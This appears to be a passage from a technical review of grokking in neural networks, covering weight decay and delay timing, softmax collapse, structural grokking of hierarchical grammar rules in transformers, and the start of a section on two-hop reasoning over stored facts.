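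Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that grokking occurs in several setups with large starting weights and weak weight decay. Training first moves toward the solution that fixed features would give, and later toward one with a smaller norm or a wider margin between right and wrong answers. They add that gradient descent itself has biases late in training, including one toward wider margins, and that these could cause the transition without weight decay, though perhaps less sharply. Boursier and colleagues also describe the transition without decay as later and less sharp. On this account, weight decay mainly speeds up a transition that can happen without it.

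### A delay with fixed features

A network can also generalize late without learning new features. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) gives an exact solution for models that are linear in their weights. A simple example of such a model is Musat's two-weight model, which computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on the single example 1 + 1 = 2.

Write the two weights as 1 − *q* and 1 + *q*. On the training example, the model answers (1 − *q*) + (1 + *q*) = 2 whatever *q* is, so the training loss does nothing to change *q*. On the new question 3 + 1, it answers 3(1 − *q*) + (1 + *q*) = 4 − 2*q*, which is right only if *q* is zero. Weight decay is the only force acting on *q*. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies *q* by 1 − ηλ. By the same calculation as for the shrinking norm in *Omnigrok*, the number of steps *k* that *q* takes to fall from its starting value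 q₀ to some small value ε is

k ≈ ln(q₀/ε) / (ηλ)

Suppose *q* starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the decay is 0.001. The model fits its training example within a few dozen steps but outputs 2 for 3 + 1. Its output gets within about 0.02 of the right answer when *q* falls to 0.01, which takes ln(100)/0.0001, or about 46,000 steps. With half the decay it takes 92,000 steps, and with no decay the model outputs 2 forever. The model uses the same formula throughout, so no circuit replaces another.

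Kim proves the general version for training with squared error and momentum, using all the examples at every step. Momentum carries a fraction β of each step into the next. If the weight penalty is part of the loss, momentum amplifies it and the delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). If the optimizer shrinks the weights in a separate step, the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), which is ten times as long at the common setting β = 0.9.

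Kim also simulated a linear model with 60 weights and eight training examples. The examples determine the weights along eight directions in the space of weights. Another 40 directions have no effect on any answer. The remaining 12 affect only the answers to new inputs, and all of the slow improvement comes from them. When Kim rescaled the weights along these 12 directions partway through training, the answers to the training examples stayed the same, but the delay changed by the predicted amount.

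### What can replace weight decay

In the two-weight model, the weights don't change without weight decay because the training loss is already at its minimum. For a model to improve late without decay, something else must change the weights, and a small remaining training loss can do this.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* analyses a model of this kind. Each example has one useful input, which is the correct label (+1 or −1) multiplied by a small number ε, and many useless inputs made of random noise. The model's weight on the useful input is the product of two numbers that start small, so it grows slowly at first. The main experiments used 400 training examples and 360 useless inputs. The useless inputs quickly fit nearly all the training labels by chance, but some error remains. This error gradually increases the weight on the useful input, and the model generalizes late,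 without any weight decay.

The delay is proportional to 1/(2ε(1 − *d*/*n*)), where *d* is the number of useless inputs and *n* is the number of examples. With ε = 0.01, this comes to 500 units of training time, multiplied by a factor that depends on the starting weights and the target accuracy. Halving the strength of the useful input doubles the delay.

Weight decay hinders generalization in this model. The useful input is so faint that the model needs a large weight to use it, and weight decay penalizes large weights. Weak decay lengthens the delay, and in the example above, a decay of more than about 0.00017 keeps the model from ever reaching 95% test accuracy. Circuit efficiency can explain this harm, because the general rule here is the solution that needs larger weights, but it can't explain why there is a delay at zero decay.

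This result doesn't hold if the useless inputs outnumber the training examples, because the model can then use them to fit the labels exactly. The remaining error vanishes, the useful weight stops growing, and test accuracy stays near chance. So without weight decay, this model generalizes late only when it can't memorize the training data perfectly, whereas most networks that grok can memorize theirs perfectly.

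The loss function matters here because squared error can reach exactly zero, while the losses normally used for classification only approach it, so training with them never quite finishes. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies a linear classifier that separates two groups of points with a straight line, trained with such a loss and no weight decay. Late in training, the points nearest the line dominate the loss. If one group has more of these points than the other, they push the line off center, and it drifts back only as the weights grow.

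The delay in this experiment depended heavily on the test points. Accuracy on ordinary points reached 100% within about 100 epochs, but accuracy on points chosen to lie very close to the boundary recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. Vedantam and colleagues say that this is not the usual form of grokking. Still, the weight norm grew throughout the late improvement, so shrinking weights can't be the cause of every delay.

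### When rounding stops training

Without weight decay, networks trained on arithmetic often stop improving, even though they should be able to continue if cross-entropy never reaches zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace the problem to rounding errors in the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities.

Computers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, so adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. In the softmax sum, if the right answer contributes 1, a wrong answer whose logit is 17 lower contributes only about 0.00000004. Once every wrong answer contributes too little to change the sum, the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1, the computed loss is exactly zero, and training on that example nearly stops. Prieto and colleagues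 call this softmax collapse. A network that has memorized its data moves toward softmax collapse as it keeps lowering its loss by scaling up its logits.

They prevented the collapse either by computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers or by replacing it with StableMax, a similar formula that does not produce such extreme values. Preventing the collapse led to generalization on all the common grokking tasks, in both transformers and simpler networks. With StableMax, the networks grokked without weight decay or any other regularization. Prieto and colleagues conclude that grokking requires neither regularization nor a falling norm.

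This is the most direct evidence that delayed generalization doesn't need weight decay, because it comes from the kind of arithmetic task on which Varma and colleagues developed their circuit efficiency explanation. It also suggests that weight decay has a second effect, keeping the logits small enough for the loss to stay above zero. A network that fails to generalize without weight decay may therefore have failed because of rounding errors, rather than because nothing pushed its weights to be small. But softmax collapse only explains why training stops, not why a network that keeps training finds the general rule. The built-in tendency of gradient descent that Varma and colleagues suspected could still be part of the reason.

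### When weight decay is not enough

Kim's linear model shows that weight decay alone can produce a delay, provided the model has fitted its data and the smallest-norm solution is also good. Neither condition always holds. Truong and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity, where the answer depends on only three of 20 to 40 input bits. With a weight decay of 1, all 15 runs learned the training and test examples at about the same time. The final norm was larger than the norm at memorization, so weight decay had no high-norm solution to remove.

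The strength of the decay and the choice of optimizer also matter. On modular addition, all ten runs grokked at each of four decay strengths between 0.1 and 1, but only three of ten did at a strength of 2 and none at 5. When Truong and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent at a decay of 1, the weights shrank almost to zero before the network could memorize anything, and none of the runs grokked.

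Truong and colleagues also present a theorem, in which they argue that generalization can be delayed only if the norm is larger at memorization than after generalization. The proof assumes that weight decay is on, so the theorem doesn't apply to networks trained without it.

They also found no grokking at decay strengths of 0.001 and 0.01, but these runs lasted only 15,000 steps, which is too short to test whether grokking needs weight decay. With a decay strength of 0.01 and their learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone would take about 100,000 steps to shrink the weights to 37% of their original size.

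### What sets the waiting time

Several experiments support a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) when weight decay is used. Kim trained a small network on addition modulo 17 with 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum. In the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time to reach it was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). All the runs used the same starting weights and training examples, so they provide little evidence of how much the delay varies by chance.

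In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested far more settings. They trained 7,560 simple networks and 1,890 one-block transformers on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate (η) and weight decay (λ). Among the networks that grokked, the time to generalize was again proportional to 1/(ηλ).

When Truong and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, the average time to generalize rose by a much larger factor, roughly 120, from 840 steps to about 100,000. They also found that under AdamW the squared norm of the weights shrank at a rate of 1.4ηλ. This is slower than the 2ηλ that weight decay alone would produce, probably because the gradient steps keep rebuilding some of the weights. They mistakenly describe it as 1.4 times as fast as expected because they compare it with ηλ.

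Pracher and colleagues derive the 1/(ηλ) timing from feature learning, and in their theory weight decay plays an unusual role. It keeps the network's outputs slightly short of their targets, even on the training examples. For a network with one hidden layer, the missing fraction of each component of the target is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the decay strength (suitably scaled) and Λ measures how easily the network's current features can produce that component. With λ = 0.01, a component with Λ = 1.98 falls 1% short, while one with Λ = 0.02 falls 50% short. The largest relative errors are therefore in the components that the features represent worst. These errors strengthen the missing features while weight decay weakens them, and the network generalizes once the useful features are strong enough. Weight decay thus helps by leaving some error to learn from. In circuit efficiency, it helps by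 penalizing the more expensive circuit.

The theory covers squared error, a weight penalty in the loss and networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights. It analyses one component at a time and assumes, without proof, that the remaining error strengthens the matching feature. As a check, Pracher and colleagues measured the features of a network learning addition modulo 97. The features' periodic structure, which suits the task, kept strengthening between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. The theory also predicts that too much decay stops the useful features from growing, and that even more decay prevents the network from fitting its training data. The grid of simple networks showed both limits, but Pracher and colleagues fitted the predicted boundaries to the observed ones, so the match tests only their shape, not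 their exact position.

### What a delay curve cannot show

Kim derives the 1/(ηλ) law for the delay from a theory with fixed features, and Pracher and colleagues derive the same law from one in which the features change. The latter point out that we can't tell the two explanations apart from timing alone.

In Kim's experiment on modular addition, for example, the timing followed the linear theory almost perfectly, so the accuracy curves alone would have suggested that the theory was right. But the network did not behave like a linear model. Kim identified the directions that affected only new answers at step 2,000 and tracked the weights along them. These weights shrank several times more slowly than the excess test loss, which indicates that the features were changing.

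A smooth change inside the network can produce a sudden jump in accuracy, so the jump doesn't show that the network itself changed suddenly. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* cites work by Levi and colleagues showing that in a linear model the jump can come from the way accuracy is scored, without any new representation. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between weight norm and grokking as widely observed but the norm's causal role as unclear, and notes that generalization sometimes arrives while the norm is rising rapidly rather than falling.

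To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to look inside the network or intervene in its training:

| Explanation | What should change during the delay | What should alter the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit efficiency | how much each circuit contributes to the logits | moving the dataset size across the critical size |
| Lazy to rich | the features, which come to suit the task | smaller starting weights or outputs, even without decay |
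| Fixed features | only weights that do not affect the training answers | rescaling those weights by hand |
| Softmax collapse | very little, because the loss has rounded to zero | more precise arithmetic |

Ungrokking is the best evidence for circuit efficiency, but it can also occur in a model that doesn't contain two circuits. Suppose the two-weight model has learned both 1 + 1 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, which requires weights of (1, 1), and training continues on 3 + 1 = 4 alone. Weight decay then moves the weights to (1.2, 0.4), the smallest pair that still fits 3 + 1 = 4, and the model outputs 1.6 for 1 + 1. It has lost the general rule after training on a subset of its own data. Ungrokking is therefore good evidence that the smallest solution depends on the dataset. Varma and colleagues also found a sharp threshold, with test accuracy near zero below it, which is harder to get from such a simple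 model but still doesn't identify the circuits.

Direct evidence of displacement would require a single network that contains both circuits. An experimenter would need to locate each circuit, track its contribution to the logits throughout the delay, and measure how much norm it needs to produce a logit of a given size. Nanda and colleagues tracked the contribution of the trigonometric rule. Varma and colleagues compared norms, but between separate networks, some of which could only memorize. The decisive test would be to weaken the memorizing circuit during the plateau and strengthen the generalizing one enough to keep the training logits unchanged. If circuit efficiency is right, the total norm should fall immediately and the network should generalize sooner.

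## Why do transformers learn the hierarchical rule of a grammar late, or not at all?

Small transformers often first learn a crude rule based on word order, which fits all of their training questions, and only later switch to the hierarchical rule that English follows. Some never switch. Researchers call the late switch structural grokking. It depends on the training sentences, how much of each sentence the network has to predict, the number of layers and the random seed. It does not seem to depend on the weights shrinking.

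### One sentence and two rules

English turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) gives the example "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which has two auxiliaries. English speakers move the second, "does", because it belongs to the main clause, while "doesn't" belongs to a clause that describes the unicorn. The resulting question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" This rule is hierarchical because it depends on how words group into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. A linear rule would move whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

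The training questions fit both rules. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary is also the main one, so both rules give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" After training, the experimenter measures in-distribution accuracy on other ambiguous sentences and out-of-distribution accuracy on sentences like the first example, where the rules disagree.

Accuracy on both tests depends only on the first word of the question. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on both, while one that follows the linear rule scores 100% in distribution and 0% out of distribution. Guessing among the four auxiliaries in the data ("do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't") gives about 25%.

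The standard dataset has 100,000 examples. In half of them, the network must turn a statement into a question, and in the other half it must copy a statement unchanged. The network copies some sentences with a clause after the subject, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", but never has to turn one into a question.

A second task, tense inflection, works the same way. The network has to put "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. Under the hierarchical rule, the verb agrees with its subject, "zebra", and becomes "smiles". Under the linear rule, it agrees with the nearest noun, "peacocks", and becomes "smile".

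### Training past the usual stopping point

Earlier studies concluded that transformers fail these tests, with out-of-distribution accuracy below 20%. Those studies used early stopping, the common practice of ending training once in-distribution accuracy stops improving. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained past that point. They ran networks of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers for 300,000 steps on the question and tense tasks, with ten random seeds for each depth.

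In a third task, which ran for 400,000 steps, the network had to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. The test strings had patterns of opening and closing brackets that never occurred in training. The network had to choose the right closing bracket for one opened at least ten symbols earlier.

On all three tasks, accuracy on new structures kept rising long after in-distribution accuracy had levelled off. For questions at the best depth, Murty and colleagues report that average accuracy rose from under 40% at the point where early stopping would have ended training to under 90% at the end. For tense, the average rose from under 50% to under 80%. Several seeds came close to 100%.

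Depth strongly affected whether transformers learned the hierarchical rule. For each depth, Murty and colleagues counted how many of the ten seeds ever passed 80% accuracy out of distribution. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, while the shallowest and deepest networks succeeded rarely or never. They report this pattern for the question and tense tasks but not for the bracket task. All networks trained for the same number of steps, so the experiment does not show whether the deepest ones can't learn the rule or just need more training.

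Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a similar pattern in 270 small transformers that judged whether a string of brackets was valid. Every valid training string was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them all by checking the nesting or by just counting. Strings such as ")(", with equal numbers in the wrong order, separate the two rules. None of the one-layer networks learned to check nesting. Two-layer networks tended to, and three-layer networks varied widely. No single depth is best for every task, since two layers worked best here, while later experimenters adopted six for questions and four for tense.

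### The norm rises whether or not the network succeeds

Murty and colleagues tracked three internal properties of their networks every 3,000 steps. The first was the weight norm, adjusted for the number of layers. The second was attention sparsity, which is high when the network draws on only a few words at a time. The third was tree-structuredness, which measures how well the network can be imitated by a simpler computation that builds each phrase from smaller ones, following a tree.

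The norm and attention sparsity rose in all the networks compared, so neither predicted success. The shallow networks ended with the largest norms and the sparsest attention, but never learned the hierarchical rule. Tree-structuredness also rose in every network, but it was highest at the depth that generalized best. Even in networks that failed the test, the trees were close to correct English syntax, so finding the right phrases was not enough. The networks whose computation followed the phrases most closely generalized best.

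These results are a problem for any account in which a falling norm causes late generalization, such as the one in *Omnigrok*, because the late improvement came while the norm was rising. The circuit efficiency explanation is harder to rule out, because the total norm can grow while a network shifts towards the circuit that needs less norm to produce the same logits, provided the logits grow too. Murty and colleagues did not measure the norm each rule needs.

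Weight decay was probably weak in these runs. Murty and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 but don't give the strength of the decay. If they left it at 0.01, PyTorch's default, decay alone would take 1/(0.0001 × 0.01), or a million steps, to shrink the weights to 37% of their original size. That is more than three times the length of the runs.

Networks can also learn the hierarchical rule without weight decay. Li and colleagues examined 79 six-layer networks trained on questions with no weight decay. After 300,000 steps, all had perfect in-distribution accuracy, but out of distribution they split into a group that followed the linear rule and a group that followed the hierarchical rule. They looked only at the final networks, so we can't tell from this whether the hierarchical group learned its rule late.

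Li and colleagues varied weight decay in the bracket task. Weight decay made networks with one or three layers more likely to count brackets, but made two-layer networks more likely to check nesting. If weight decay favors the rule that needs a smaller weight norm, then which rule it favors depends on the network's depth. The circuit efficiency explanation allows for this, but we can't tell from the rules alone which one weight decay will favor.

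Tree-structuredness predicted success better than the norm did, but this doesn't show that it causes success. Li and colleagues tested whether another predictor was causal. In 59 of their 79 question networks, at least one attention head (a component that selects which earlier words to use) focused on the main auxiliary, and these networks were more likely to follow the hierarchical rule. But replacing the attention of these heads with an average or uniform pattern changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. In the bracket task, disabling one type of head that predicted the nesting rule even made networks follow that rule more often.

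### Why it helps to predict every word

The failures in earlier studies had another cause besides early stopping and depth. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that those studies had trained their networks to produce only the question, whereas Murty and colleagues had trained theirs to predict the statement as well. They compared five training objectives:

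| Objective | What the network has to predict |
| --- | --- |
| Language modeling | every word of the statement and the question |
| Sequence-to-sequence | the question, after a separate part of the network reads the statement |
| Prefix language modeling | the question, with one network handling both sentences |
| Classification | only the auxiliary that comes first in the question |
| Cloze completion | the auxiliaries that the experimenter has blanked out of the question |

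They tested these objectives on English questions, German questions, tense inflection, turning active sentences into passive ones, and a simple agreement task in which the network continues a sentence with the right form of the verb. Some objectives did not suit every task. They trained each combination of objective and task with five seeds, and most runs lasted 300,000 steps, or 24 passes through the data.

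Nearly all the networks reached about 100% accuracy in distribution, but only those trained on language modeling did well out of distribution on all five tasks. They averaged roughly 75% on English questions and on tense, and some seeds reached 100% on every task. Generalization again came much later than in-distribution success.

Ahuja and colleagues then varied the depth from 2 to 16 layers, along with the number of attention heads and the width, to test whether the other objectives just needed a different network. None matched language modeling on English questions. Prefix language modeling with a 12-layer network came closest, averaging 60%, with perfect scores on three of five seeds. On German questions and passives, a version of prefix language modeling did match language modeling, so a network doesn't always need to predict the statement too.

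Longer training and a better depth can't by themselves explain why Murty and colleagues succeeded where others had failed, because sequence-to-sequence networks still failed on questions after 300,000 steps at every depth that Ahuja and colleagues tried. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, also learned the hierarchical rule for questions with language modeling but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective, so the effect of the training objective isn't specific to transformers.

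The sequence-to-sequence networks did score well on tense, but probably by a shortcut. The subject of the main verb is always the first noun in that dataset, so a network can score perfectly by making the verb agree with it. Ahuja and colleagues found that tree-structuredness stayed low in these networks. They also trained a simple classifier to identify each word's grammatical category from the network's last layer, and it was right 50% of the time, compared with 99% for networks trained by language modeling. A high score on tense is therefore weaker evidence for the hierarchical rule than a high score on questions.

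### Both rules in one network

To find out what happens during the delay, Ahuja and colleagues looked for each rule inside a single network. They put a gate on each of its 48 attention heads, froze the weights, and trained only the gates. Each gate ended up open or closed, and a penalty for every open gate favored small sets of heads. They chose the examples used to train the gates according to which rule they wanted the set of heads to follow.

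At step 15,000 the full network scored 30% out of distribution, but it scored 100% with only one set of heads left on. With a different set, it scored 0% out of distribution and 100% in distribution, as the linear rule would.

They repeated the search every 1,000 steps. A set of heads that followed the linear rule first appeared at about step 6,000, and one that followed the hierarchical rule at about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both persisted for most of the remaining training. So the parts needed for the hierarchical rule are in place early, and most of the delay is the time the full network takes to rely on them. Nanda and colleagues found something similar in modular addition, where the trigonometric rule grew for thousands of epochs before test accuracy improved.

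The search failed on networks with random weights, so the gates alone can't create either rule. But Ahuja and colleagues used 100 out-of-distribution examples to guide the search for the hierarchical rule, and in a trained network it may have combined heads that don't normally act as a unit. The search also generally found neither rule in networks with one head per layer, although these networks averaged about 70% accuracy out of distribution.

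A network like this would allow a direct test of the circuit efficiency theory. The survival of the linear rule doesn't contradict the theory, which allows a less efficient circuit to still produce part of the output. But Ahuja and colleagues did not measure how much norm each set of heads uses, so we don't know whether the hierarchical rule is more efficient.

### Memorization or a rival rule?

The evidence on structural grokking fits a competition between two rules better than the shift from memorization to generalization that Murty and colleagues describe. Before the late improvement, the network is already almost perfect on new sentences of the kind it was trained on, which it could not achieve by memorizing answers alone.

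The networks' errors also suggest that they learn the linear rule first. A network that had only memorized its training questions would have to guess on unfamiliar ones, and would get about 25% right. Qin and colleagues trained networks on the original question data, and all of them fell to 0% accuracy out of distribution once the training loss had converged. To get every question wrong, a network has to choose the wrong auxiliary consistently, as the linear rule does. Accuracy began to rise only after this drop.

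The competition between the two rules also disappears when some of the training data fit only one of them. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones. The network then generalized perfectly within a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find a set of heads that followed the linear rule, even after trying 128 settings of the search. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, generalization accuracy stayed at 0%, and they found no set of heads that followed the hierarchical rule. The network therefore learns the hierarchical rule late because another rule fits the ambiguous data equally well, not because the hierarchical rule is slow to learn in itself.

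This is delayed generalization to a different kind of case from those in the training data. It isn't grokking by the strict definition, because accuracy on new cases of the same kind as the training data is high from early on. Qin and colleagues draw the same distinction, though they add that memorization could count as one more rule that fits the training data.

Because of this difference, the circuit-efficiency argument for a critical dataset size doesn't apply here. That argument depends on each new example making memorization less efficient, but the linear rule already gets every new ambiguous question right. Adding more of these questions therefore makes neither rule less efficient and can't change which one is favored. If the data favor the hierarchical rule, it must be through the variety of sentences or through what else the network has to predict.

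### Is the hierarchical grammar simpler?

A rule that moves the first auxiliary looks simpler than one that finds the main clause and moves its auxiliary. Ahuja and colleagues argue that the hierarchical rule can become the simpler one when a network has to model whole sentences, because a grammar built from reusable phrases can then be shorter than one that lists which words may follow which. They tested the idea on simple subject-verb agreement, where they could write out complete grammars by hand.

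They compared the grammars with Bayes' rule:

p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G)

Here G is a grammar and D is the training data. The prior, p(G), is higher for simpler grammars. Each extra category of phrase halves one of its factors, and extra rules lower it further. The likelihood, p(D | G), is higher for grammars that generate the observed sentence patterns and little else. Their product is proportional to the posterior probability, which balances simplicity against fit.

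The comparison had four grammars. In the hierarchical grammar, verbs agree with their subjects, and in the linear grammar, with the nearest noun. A flat grammar simply lists every sentence pattern in the training data. A one-state grammar lets any kind of word follow any other. Ahuja and colleagues scored them on two sets of patterns, one with 120 patterns and one with only 12. The scores are logarithms, so a number closer to zero is better:

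| Grammar | Prior, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Prior, 12 patterns | Fit, 12 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | **−1006** | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Flat list | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

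With 120 sentence patterns, the hierarchical grammar has the best balance of simplicity and fit. It has 38 rules, compared with 63 for the linear grammar, and fits the data almost as well. Transformers trained on sentences with these patterns chose the correct main verb form in nearly 100% of out-of-distribution sentences. With 12 patterns, the one-state grammar has the best balance, and transformers scored about 50%, showing no preference for either rule. Both training sets had 50,000 sentences, so the difference came from the variety of the data, not its amount.

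Ahuja and colleagues describe the second case as one in which a simpler, non-hierarchical grammar wins. That is true of the one-state grammar, which belongs to the same broad family as the linear one. But the grammar that follows the linear rule scores −220, which is worse than the hierarchical grammar's −203. If transformers chose the better of the two rules, they should have generalized hierarchically in both cases. The result makes sense only if a third option, with no agreement rule, can win. Even so, two-layer networks trained on the 12 patterns followed the linear rule, so the networks didn't follow the third option at every depth.

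The scores also depend on how compactly the grammars are written. When Ahuja and colleagues used a search procedure to merge redundant categories, the hierarchical grammar's lead on the 120 patterns shrank from 229 to 67. On the 12 patterns, the search turned the hierarchical grammar into one that also allowed sentences with linear agreement. Changing the strength of the preference for simplicity did not alter the main results.

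This comparison resembles circuit efficiency, since the description of the flat list grows steeply with the number of patterns while that of a grammar grows slowly. But it uses the length of a description, whereas circuit efficiency uses the size of the weights, and Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation between the best grammar and what transformers learn. The comparison also doesn't explain why the hierarchical grammar is learned late, which Ahuja and colleagues say remains unclear. If it is the better explanation, we might expect a network to adopt it at once.

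### The sentences that teach the rule

Qin and colleagues traced the preference for the hierarchical rule to center-embedded sentences, in which one clause interrupts another, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

Center-embedded sentences can appear among the statements that the network copies, but not among the training questions, where they would reveal which rule is right. Qin and colleagues kept the training questions the same and changed only the statements, using 50 random seeds for each version. When they left out the copying task or used only right-branching statements, none of the networks learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the networks strongly favored it. Every network in every version scored 100% in distribution.

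A copied statement never shows which auxiliary to move, so a network can learn the rule from it only indirectly. After "My unicorn that the dogs do like", for example, the network should predict "does" rather than "do", because the subject is the unicorn, even though the dogs are nearer. Right-branching sentences rarely pose this problem, since the subject is close to its verb. A network predicting center-embedded sentences therefore benefits from tracking which noun goes with which verb, and it can use the same ability to form questions.

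That would also help explain why language modeling works best. A network that only has to produce the copy can repeat the statement word by word without using its structure, while a language model also has to predict the statement itself. Ahuja and colleagues found that removing the copying task sharply lowered language models' out-of-distribution accuracy on questions, but not on tense.

In the tense task, Qin and colleagues could include center-embedded sentences in the main task, because these are ambiguous between the hierarchical and linear rules when their nouns are all singular or all plural. When 5% of the sentences were center-embedded, most training runs did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences. At 50%, most runs succeeded on both kinds.

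The variety of sentence structures in the training data also matters. Qin and colleagues kept the number of center-embedded statements at 50,000 but varied how many different structures they contained. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks did not learn a general rule. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had copied and to closely related ones, and guessed on the rest. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. When the data are very uniform, then, the networks do memorize, but they memorize sentence structures rather than individual answers.

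Transformers can also learn to prefer the hierarchical rule from ordinary text. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) studied encoder-decoder transformers, which generalize linearly when trained on grammatical tasks from scratch. After pretraining on natural language, they can generalize hierarchically, and their depth matters more for this than other features of their design. They need orders of magnitude less pretraining text when it is child-directed speech rather than Wikipedia or web text.

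The study in which simpler language taught the rule faster compared whole genres, which differ in vocabulary and much else. Qin and colleagues, who found that complex sentences were essential, changed a single feature of artificial sentences, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Training on meaning may also help. In *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*, Yedetore and Kim (2024) found that transformers trained on both the form and the meaning of sentences favored the hierarchical rule more than those trained on form alone.

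### Late, never, or back and forth

When the data contain both kinds of statement, out-of-distribution accuracy often swings up and down instead of rising once. Qin and colleagues measured this by checking accuracy every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the changes between checks. Over 150 checks, a steady climb from 0% to 100% gives an average change of less than one percentage point, while jumping between 20% and 80% at every check gives an average of 60 points.

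Researchers trained transformers with 50 random seeds on each of five mixtures of center-embedded and right-branching statements. On every mixture, the runs that became stable ended at either 100% or 0% out-of-distribution accuracy, which means they had committed fully to one rule. The unstable runs ended in between. Mixed data produced more unstable runs, and on some mixtures the stable runs split between the two rules, although they differed only in their random seed. Training loss and in-distribution accuracy were smooth and nearly identical across seeds, so the usual training curves don't show which rule a network is following.

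Small changes in the mixture had large effects. Replacing 1% of the center-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule much less likely. Networks given 99% right-branching statements consistently learned the linear rule, but those given only right-branching statements learned neither rule and scored about 25%.

Qin and colleagues conclude that structural grokking comes from competition between parts of the training data that favor different rules. Without that competition, they say, a network learns one of the rules immediately. This explains why the switch can happen late, since a network that hasn't stabilized on one rule can still change. It doesn't predict which seeds will switch or when.

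The split between seeds persists with longer training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 80 seeds per setting on questions for 600,000 steps, twice the usual number. When 10% of the statements favored the hierarchical rule, some seeds ended near 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Raising this share made the hierarchical rule more likely, but even at 100% some seeds still followed the linear rule. The researchers suggest that the data may have lacked variety. Seeds that ended at 0% might still switch with more training, but doubling the usual number of steps was not enough for every seed to do so.

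Zhao and colleagues also found that shallow networks fail differently from deeper ones. With 90% of the statements favoring the hierarchical rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, while some ended at 0%. The three-layer networks applied neither the hierarchical nor the linear rule consistently. In the depth experiment of Murty and colleagues, networks at 70% and 0% would both have counted as failures, because neither passes 80%.

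Zhao and colleagues found two groups of seeds even when they measured the loss, which changes smoothly with the probability the network gives to the right answer. The split is therefore not just a product of scoring each answer as right or wrong. In the bracket task, Li and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of training examples separately, and found that both mattered about equally. In the most extreme cases, changing only one of them moved out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

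An average learning curve can hide how individual networks learn. If eight of ten seeds reach 100% and two stay at 0%, the average is 80%, although no network scores near 80%. If the eight switch at different times, the average rises gradually even when each switch is abrupt. The gradual rise that Murty and colleagues report is an average over ten seeds, so it can't show how quickly a single network changes from one rule to the other.

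## Can longer training teach a transformer to combine stored facts?

Longer training can teach a transformer to combine two facts stored in its weights, but in the best-known experiment this worked only for facts that had already appeared in other combinations during training. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on invented facts and on some of the conclusions that follow from them. The model memorized those conclusions early but could derive new ones only after about 50 times as much training.

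This is implicit reasoning, because the network has to answer without writing out the intermediate step. Unlike the grammar results, it is also grokking in the strict sense, because the network at first failed even on ordinary new cases.

### Atomic and inferred facts

An atomic fact is a single link between two things, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". An inferred fact follows from atomic facts by a rule. These two give "Barack's wife was born in 1964". In general, the two-hop rule is

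(h, p, b) and (b, q, t) ⟹ (h, p, q, t)

Here h is the head entity (Barack), p and q are relations ("wife" and "born in"), b is the bridge entity (Michelle) and t is the tail entity (1964). The network receives h, p and q, but not b, and has to produce t.

Wang and colleagues generated the facts at random, so that no network could have learned them beforehand or inferred one from another. The main setup has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 facts, each linking it to a random other entity, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. A random guess at the tail entity, the one a fact links to, is right 1 time in 2,000.

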